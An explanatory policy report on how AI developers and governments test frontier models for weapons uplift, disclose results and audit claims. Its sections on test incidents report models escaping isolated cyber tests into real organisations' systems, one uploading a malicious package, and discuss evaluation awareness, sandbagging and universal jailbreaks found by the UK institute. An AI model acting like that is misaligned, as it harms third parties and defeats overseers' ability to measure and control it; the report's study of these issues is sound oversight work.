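- Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days. The estimate for Opus 5.5 had been 8.4.
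- Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In the rare-earth scenario, 14 of 16 said so.
- A team of bacteriophage experts submitted the highest-rated report, but no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data. It was poor at judging how new an idea was and which technical details mattered, and it cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

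The time savings suggest large uplift, while the feasibility scores and poor judgment suggest the model can't replace a specialist. No formula combines these results, so Anthropic had to decide that the weaknesses mattered more, and that people's work on these scenarios was a fair guide to how a weapons team would perform. The teams also ran into problems with the software around the model, which Anthropic didn't necessarily blame on the model. If those problems held the teams back, the exercise may have understated what the model could do, even though the model's developer ran it.

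Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what higher number would have changed its decision. The graders' estimate rose by almost 80% between two models released seven weeks apart, and he still called the overall improvement modest. Two more rises of that size would take the estimate to about 48 working days, and readers of the published results cannot tell whether that would count as replacing a specialist.

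He also argued that someone will at some point find a way round the weaknesses that hold these models back, and he was "not convinced" that such tests would give warning of such a sudden advance. The worry is plausible because Anthropic's conclusion depends heavily on those weaknesses, and a new tool or a better way of working with the model might remove one of them after the model has been tested and released. In August, the analysis of misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had listed a related limitation, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

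A missed advance could reach the vetted organisations that use Mythos and anyone who found a serious jailbreak, but not everyone immediately, because Anthropic restricts dual-use biology in Fable anyway.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Most of this evidence consists of experts' opinions about written work. Finding out whether a model helps novices do laboratory work requires testing them in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience.

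The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. They got goals and safety training but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

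The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Almost nobody did.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
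| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference in the actual results was statistically significant. But among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without it, and this difference was significant. People with AI also got further on average. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

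Only nine people finished the central tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A trial like this would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, and a tripling about 73% of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled results from all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned. Their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have made people somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

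The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, people who had AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. These shifts are a reason for caution about the Mythos 5.2 exercise, in which participants judged for themselves what they could have done without the model.

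Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial, and one of its two senior authors also worked at METR. The Frontier Model Forum, the philanthropic funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded it. The Forum represents the companies whose models were tested, and staff from several of them helped with the study's design and operations. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over design or implementation. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group, which would have made it hard to bias the result afterwards. The models ran without safety classifiers, which an outside team probably couldn't have arranged without the developers' cooperation.

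Computer-based tests gave different results from the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without. The exception was a set of long written virology problems, on which novices did about equally well with and without AI. Part of the difference from the laboratory trial must come from the tasks, since a novice can copy a correct answer into a test but still has to keep cells alive by hand.

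Participants in the laboratory trial could use Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter protections as a precaution. The trial doesn't show that Anthropic was too cautious. An effect at the upper end of the interval would be serious, and the average for a group of novices may not indicate much about the most capable of them. The trial also didn't cover obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or joining the steps into a complete project, and AI's effect on those tasks might be larger or smaller.

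The trial is even less informative about later models. Participants started with Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's models of the time, including o3, and got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last weeks. The trial had been over for more than a year by the time Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2. Users may also have become better at getting help from models, and newer tools can check sequences or automate parts of the work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk.

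Mid-2025 models already beat experts on several written biology tests, but novices who used them still struggled in the laboratory. Developers can't tell from higher written scores since then how much that has changed. Someone would have to repeat the trial with current models, and developers would probably have released newer ones by the time the results came out.

### When the tests themselves go wrong

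Developers can also be mistaken about the conditions of their own tests. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic searched its own records in response, and nine days later its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

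Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth. In each case Claude was taking a cyber test built by the same outside partner, without the cyber safeguards that released models have. The instructions said the test was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

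The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. To save time, the company used AI agents for the search, and they missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while preparing material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

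Anthropic had held the records of the January incident for about seven months. It began looking because a competitor had disclosed a similar problem, and it found the last case because it was preparing to show transcripts to an outsider. So a developer can have exclusive access to a fact without knowing it, and outsiders without that access can help the developer find it.

These incidents were failures of the models and the test setup, and nobody was trying to misuse Claude. They still matter for misuse thresholds because a cyber test measures ability only if the testers know what the model can reach. A model with unexpected internet access might look up a solution and score too high, or waste effort on the wrong system and score too low. The intrusions also showed that Claude could get into some real systems, whereas success in a simulation is only indirect evidence of that.

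Government testers have had trouble too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, which was then its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

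Another difficulty is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, looked at Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Such measurements require access to a model's internals, but cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated how much the awareness changed the results, or in which direction.

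Those audits looked at conduct, and biology tests, which measure capability, may not have the same problem. The danger for them would be sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging in Mythos 5.1, but the company also rated the model among the most capable it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected.

### Revisions and disputed verdicts

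Developers do correct themselves, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology blocks. After the cyber incidents, it also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

Revisions to a threshold are harder to interpret. Anthropic put three new versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The second took effect on 26 May, the same month Anthropic rewrote its novel-weapons threshold. In June it launched Mythos 5, a model it found hard to judge against that threshold. The rewrite may only have made the wording more precise, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing each change. But when a company changes the standard shortly before a close decision, outsiders have to work out whether the model would have passed the old one.

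A company can also doubt its test after seeing the result. One of Anthropic's tests measures how well a model can plan and run a simulated influence campaign, which is a different danger from the catastrophic attacks discussed here. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and the targets were simulated people. These criticisms are fair, but they also applied before anyone saw the score, so Anthropic could have decided in advance what a score in that range would mean.

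Outsiders sometimes draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's biology decision on Mythos 5.2 but rejected its conclusion that the model had not passed a separate threshold for automating AI research. He cited a METR estimate, published days earlier, that AI was making such research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Because the estimate was so close to two, small choices about measurement could change the conclusion.

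Comparing one company's verdicts with another's is even harder. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber abilities. In September, Anthropic saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, even though the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test that Anthropic reported. Astra may have been better at hacking, or the companies may have applied different standards. If OpenAI asked whether it could rule out a danger and Anthropic asked whether it saw signs of one, they could have reached opposite conclusions about the same model.

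## What developers and governments cannot see of each other

A government official who read both verdicts couldn't have told which explanation was right, because the evidence was in the companies' own test records. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other cannot observe. Developers face one too, since governments keep secrets about weapons, attackers and their own defences.

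### Hidden information and hidden action

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to explain the problem of hidden information. The seller knows whether the car is any good and the buyer doesn't, so buyers offer an average price and the owners of good cars stop selling. Insurers also face hidden action, because a driver with full cover may take less care and the insurer can't watch. With a misuse threshold, the hidden information is what the model can do, and the hidden action is how thoroughly the developer tested or guarded it.

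Suppose a developer runs ten tests for dangerous abilities. The model does badly on eight and alarmingly well on two, and the company's published report covers only the eight. Every sentence in the report may be true, but a regulator would think the model had done badly on every test. A rival that got the same results and reported all ten would look more dangerous, and it would gain nothing from its honesty unless someone could check both companies' results.

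Hidden action can mislead a regulator even when a company publishes every result. Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in five has a dangerous ability. A thorough test finds it 90% of the time and a hasty one 30% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. A thorough developer and a hasty one both truthfully report that they found nothing. The chance that the model is dangerous anyway is about 2% for the thorough developer and 15% for the hasty one. A regulator who couldn't tell them apart, and thought either kind of test equally likely, would put both at about 9%, overestimating the risk for the thorough developer and underestimating it for the hasty one.

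Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. A regulator may not know that a model exists. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never released.

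A company can solve the problem of hidden information by handing over its results. Hidden action is harder to solve, because a regulator has to find out how the company got those results and then judge whether it tried hard enough.

### When a regulator gets too much

Requiring companies to hand over more information has its own risks. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that companies and other participants can overwhelm a US agency with complex information. Administrative law neither limits what they submit nor ensures that officials can keep up. Some court doctrines meant to keep decisions open make this worse, because they encourage participants to send too much rather than too little. Wagner calls the result "information capture" and blames Congress and the courts for failing to require any filtering.

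A developer could overwhelm a regulator with documents without meaning to. Anthropic's wider search for cyber incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. An official who received all of them would have learned less than from a short account of the four incidents. The official could use AI to search them, but Anthropic's AI agents missed an important set of transcripts the first time. Having too many documents may also be a harder problem to fix than having none, because officials may believe that they have checked the model when they haven't.

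So a useful disclosure rule has to single out the important information as well as make it available. It might require a company to name the result that worries it most, say what would change its mind, or let someone else choose which records it discloses.

### The nuclear classifier

Governments know more than developers about nuclear weapons, and the law restricts what developers can learn. A tester has to know the right answer to judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a weapon, and much of that information is classified. US law treats most information about weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. A company that hired physicists to write realistic questions and a full answer key could therefore break the law, and the document would be a target for theft.

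In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attacking each model as an adversary might to see whether it would give away dangerous information. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

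After a year of this, the two sides started building a safeguard together. NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could simply show the other what it had. Anthropic describes how they got round this:

1. NNSA drew up a list of indicators, meaning signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
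2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Using example prompts from NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
4. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

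The security agency told Anthropic which conversations to worry about without having to share the physics behind those conclusions. Anthropic said that bridging the gap between the agency and a private company had been harder than the technical work.

Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) led with its 96% accuracy in testing. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were harmless. Flagging none of 80 harmless prompts is still compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

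Almost all real conversations about nuclear topics are innocent. Suppose one in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999, so more than nine in ten flags would be mistakes.

Anthropic saw false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had prompted people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from members of Anthropic's red team, who were testing Claude and didn't know the classifier was running. The announcement gave no error rates for real traffic.

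The test had another limit, which more data from Anthropic wouldn't have fixed. It measured agreement with NNSA's labels on prompts based on NNSA's examples. If the agency had omitted a route to a weapon from its list, the test would probably have missed it too, and Anthropic couldn't see the classified reasoning that might have revealed the omission. Anthropic had to take the list partly on trust, as a regulator does with a system card.

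For nuclear weapons, the claim that only the developer has the necessary knowledge is false. Anthropic could build and run the classifier, but it needed the government to say where the refusal line should go. It offered to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could work with NNSA in the same way.

### Are biology and cyber alike?

In biology, most of the science is public. Universities, companies and hospitals employ people who can judge whether an answer would help someone grow a virus, and a developer can hire them without a government's permission. States mainly hold back knowledge about attackers and defences. An intelligence agency might know that a foreign programme has been stuck on one step for years, in which case a model's help with that step matters far more to uplift than its average score. Health officials know how quickly they could detect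 an outbreak and how much vaccine they have, which affects how much harm an attack would do.

A government could pass some of this on in a list of indicators, as NNSA did for nuclear weapons. But the resulting biology classifier would probably do worse than the nuclear one, because harmless and harmful questions resemble each other much more in biology. Few people outside weapons laboratories need to discuss the details of a warhead, but vaccine researchers may ask many of the same questions as an attacker. This is why Anthropic's biology safeguards had been blocking so much legitimate work.

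Published science also makes the law harder to apply. New York's RAISE Act excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in substantially similar form. A weapon design that only a government holds clearly falls outside that exclusion. But a biology answer might contain ten facts that are each in a journal, while the danger comes from the model choosing those ten and correcting the user's mistakes. Lawyers could argue about whether such an answer is "substantially similar" to what the journals contain.

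In cybersecurity, both sides have secrets that quickly go out of date. Intelligence agencies know of unfixed software flaws, how foreign hackers work, and where government networks are weak. But a developer's model may find such weaknesses first, so a company could learn of a flaw in a government's defences before the government does. Anthropic's Mythos was reportedly able to identify thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank. Private security firms monitor attacks on their customers, so they know things that neither the developer nor the state does.

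A list of cyber indicators would need constant revision, since a flaw that is dangerous today may be harmless once everyone has installed the fix. Because the US government's cyber threshold is classified, most people at a developer may be unable to check their model against it. Biology and cyber both require some exchange of secrets, but in neither is knowledge divided as clearly as in the nuclear case, where the state understood the weapon and the company the model.

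### What developers have to disclose

The European Union has the most detailed disclosure rules. Under its AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must test them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) spells out how. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies following the code comply with the act, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

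A company that has signed must send the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. It can redact only what national security law requires. Much of the report covers hidden information, including the topics on which the model should refuse, all relevant test results, and a comparison of the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when fully elicited. The company must also justify its decision that the risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that justification would fail. Naming these conditions is similar to what Mowshowitz wanted for Mythos 5.2, a statement of what would have changed Anthropic's decision.

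Other parts of the report are about hidden action. The company describes how it elicited the model's abilities and what access and resources its testers had. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection stops the company from choosing flattering samples, but five can easily miss a problem. If 10% of the runs had gone wrong, for example because a software fault stopped the model early, five samples would include a faulty run only about 41% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and fifty would include a faulty run more than 99% of the time.

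If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can submit its full report up to 15 business days late, provided it supplies an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The model may already be in use by the time the full report arrives.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, order a company to reduce risks, have a model withdrawn, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. The European Commission said in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it would try technical discussions with companies first. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for the most advanced models.

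The summer's hacking incidents soon tested the voluntary approach. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the two companies had given the AI Office documents about the incidents, and that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents at all. Even so, officials could tell that the companies' accounts left something out, which readers of a published report usually cannot do.

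American state laws reveal less. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does a registration deadline for large developers. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported. This is how things stood in early December 2026:

| | Status | Main disclosures | Outside assessment |
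|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | In use, with enforcement of the AI Act since August 2026 | Detailed report to the AI Office | Required, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force | Public framework and model reports; incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use to the state | Optional, but the company must say whether it used any |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | As in California, plus registration with details of ownership and contacts | Optional, with the same duty to say so |
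| Illinois SB 315 | Starts in 2027 | Similar to New York | Required |

In its final wording, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before releasing a model. A system card can satisfy this duty, so the public may learn little new about companies that already publish one. The private disclosures could matter more. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the state, a large developer must send a new oversight office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. California already has a similar rule. From these summaries, officials at least learn about risks from models that nobody outside the company has seen.

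Under the RAISE Act, the state can fine large developers, which have annual revenues above $500 million, for breaking their own frameworks. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This makes a voluntary threshold partly binding, although a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Developers will have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". Most of the definition requires death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to evade its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. Anthropic's four cyber-test incidents would probably not have qualified, because they caused no reported injuries and the company found no attempt at concealment. The EU code, by contrast,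 treats near misses as a possible reason to update a Model Report. A draft federal bill from mid-2026 would also drop the requirement of actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But the bill would block states from regulating AI development for three years, which could displace the California, New York and Illinois laws.

Public reports will always leave some information out, because a company that published every request its classifiers fail to catch would help attackers, and because companies have trade secrets to protect. New York lets developers redact for these reasons if they describe what they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records requests, so citizens will have to rely on officials to read much of this material for them. The oversight office can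 pass these documents to other government bodies, and Narayan suggests that states could share them through a platform that financial regulators already use.

### Employees and auditors

All these reports come from the company. Whistleblowers can reveal what it would rather leave out, such as an instruction to cut a test short or a warning that a manager ignored. They are therefore most useful against hidden action, which may not show up in the results. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers and require developers to set up an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously. New York's legislators dropped similar protections from the final version of the RAISE Act, a decision CSIS called a missed opportunity. In Europe, a general directive already protects whistleblowers, and the AI Office now has a secure tool they can use to report violations, according to *Commission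 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

But employees can report only what they have noticed. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have noticed its January incident at the time, so legal protection would have made no difference. Someone outside the company also has to judge whether a complaint describes negligence or an ordinary disagreement about how to run a test.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also compare the company's practices with outside standards. Depending on the audit, they might interview staff and examine a model's internals, training records, records of how the company divides its computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. For a misuse threshold, auditors could use the computing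 records to see how much effort went into elicitation. Sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, with only part of the audit team allowed to see it.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far people can rely on an audit:

- AAL-1 is the best that anyone does today. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. They recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
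- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at risks across the whole organisation. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

An AAL-1 auditor might confirm that a biology test produced the score the company published. Finding out whether the company also ran a second, undisclosed test would require more access, and ruling that out might require AAL-4. Six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors by 31 December. Depending on what the companies let them see, those auditors could therefore do anything from checking published figures to conducting a serious investigation.

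Developers usually pay for their own audits, which gives auditors a reason to please them. Developers can also currently influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential material, as Anthropic could with METR's summary of Claude Opus 5.5. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, impose cooling-off periods on people who move between auditing and industry, and create a body to audit the auditors. Because a change to a model or its classifiers can make a finding misleading within days or weeks, they also want audits that state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and automated monitoring between the deeper reviews.

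Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work at organisations that already test frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research, and stand to gain from more demand for such work. Their diagnosis is still persuasive, because readers can't tell from published reports what a company has left out. It is less clear whether enough competent and independent auditors exist, and Brundage and colleagues list a shortage of them among the most urgent problems.

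### Disclosure and the people who read it

Governments can fill some gaps in their knowledge by requiring a company to say whether it has a more capable model that it hasn't released, which topics its model should refuse, whether outsiders tested the model and for how long, and whether the company has changed its threshold since the last model. An official with no training in machine learning could read the answers and notice if one was missing.

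Other gaps remain even after the company has answered truthfully. METR had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5, but only someone who has done elicitation can judge what a tester could miss in that time. A list of random samples is useful only to a reader who can recognise when a model failed because of faulty software and would otherwise have succeeded. The Mythos 5.2 exercise has both a gap in disclosure and a gap in expertise. Anthropic could close the first by publishing the score that would have changed its decision. For the second, a regulator would need biologists, and perhaps intelligence analysts, to judge whether a low feasibility score on a bacteriophage plan is informative about a weapons team.

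A disclosure law can do little about government secrets. Someone has to decide which parts of a classified assessment would help a developer, then rewrite them so the developer's staff are allowed to read them. That takes people who know the weapon or the attacker and also understand what information a classifier can use. NNSA spent a year testing Claude before it shared its list.

New York will be an early test of whether governments that require disclosure have enough staff who can evaluate it. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the oversight office's first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). In November, the state's attorney general set up a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The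 oversight office can charge its running costs to the large developers, so money may not be the main obstacle. It will have to find people who can tell a thorough test from a hasty one, and most employers who want such people are the companies it oversees.

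## How much testing capacity governments have built

Britain has been competing for technical staff since 2023, and its AI Security Institute now employs more than 100. The institute tests models before release and has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested. The equivalent American centre has about an eighth of its budget. The US National Security Agency (NSA) probably knows more about cyberattacks than either, but it works in secret. The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal powers, but has held them only since August 2026.

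### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By its own account, it has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Its chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government for less than companies pay.

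Eric Schmidt's claim that nobody in government could get AI regulation right is hard to apply to an institute with this staff. But the institute is still small. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a law that would cover companies spending, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research, and the institute's budget is less than a tenth of that.

When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they told Parliament that it worked on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and did not rule on free speech or bias. Parallel Parliament (2025), which reproduces the debate, also records a plan for the institute to work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Working with the laboratory should help the institute judge uplift. The institute had argued in 2024 that state evaluators were uniquely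 placed to bring national security information into their tests.

The institute's access to models depends on the companies' consent. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, despite an agreement at a summit the previous November (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). Access has improved since then. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere have signed agreements with the British government that include commitments to work with the institute, and Google DeepMind has a research partnership with the institute (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). Microsoft followed in May 2026.

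None of this gives the institute a right to see a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The companies with the most advanced models are mostly American or Chinese, which limits what a British law could achieve. American policy might also restrict access. The White House has a confidential framework for testing models, and outsiders don't know whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

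### What Britain's tests have found

The AI Security Institute published the first overview of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report covers two years of work on more than 30 models. It describes trends and doesn't rank companies.

In biology, the institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with relevant PhDs or similar experience averaged 38%, while by 2025 the best models scored up to about 61%. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, experts averaged 44% and the best models scored about 83%. In mid-2025 a model beat experts for the first time at diagnosing problems from images, such as photographs of bacterial colonies.

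Another study measured uplift directly by having non-experts write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of about 54% in the AI group. The institute also carried out selected AI-written protocols in a laboratory to check its feasibility scoring.

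But a feasible protocol is only part of the work. In the American trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI were no more likely than those without it to complete the three central laboratory tasks. The institute did find in internal studies that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no figures, and persistence could explain the second finding, since persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work. Models also had trouble designing plasmids (small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish, even when they could find all the pieces.

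The cyber results showed faster change:

| | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level tasks | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% |
| Tasks that usually take a human ten years' experience | None completed | First one completed |
| Length of task a model can finish half the time, in expert working time | Under 10 minutes in early 2023 | Over an hour |

Models did worse when they had to carry out a long attack in stages on a simulated computer network. They were increasingly able to complete the easiest of the first three stages but seldom completed the other two, even when the institute tested each stage separately.

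By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the AI Security Institute's multi-step attack simulations from beginning to end, according to the institute's list of publications. The institute had estimated the previous December that the length of cyber tasks models could handle was doubling about every eight months. By May, it reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded the earlier trend. A government that based a threshold on the December estimate would have had to revise it within half a year.

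The institute's work on safeguards may be its most useful to outsiders, because it poses as an attacker against several companies' models and can compare them, which no developer can easily do. It found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. For one system, an expert needed ten minutes and used a publicly known weakness. For another, released six months later, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse. The first attack got the model to comply with 98% of harmful requests, and the second with 89%.

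The roughly 40-fold difference comes from only two systems, so it can't measure progress across the whole industry. The institute found that some other recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that safeguards were usually weaker outside biology. It also warned that a model that complies with a harmful request isn't necessarily dangerous, because its answers may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. Still, a company that tested only its own model couldn't learn that a competitor's safeguards took much longer to break.

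The companies use these findings. Beaumont reports that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities in their biological safeguards, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

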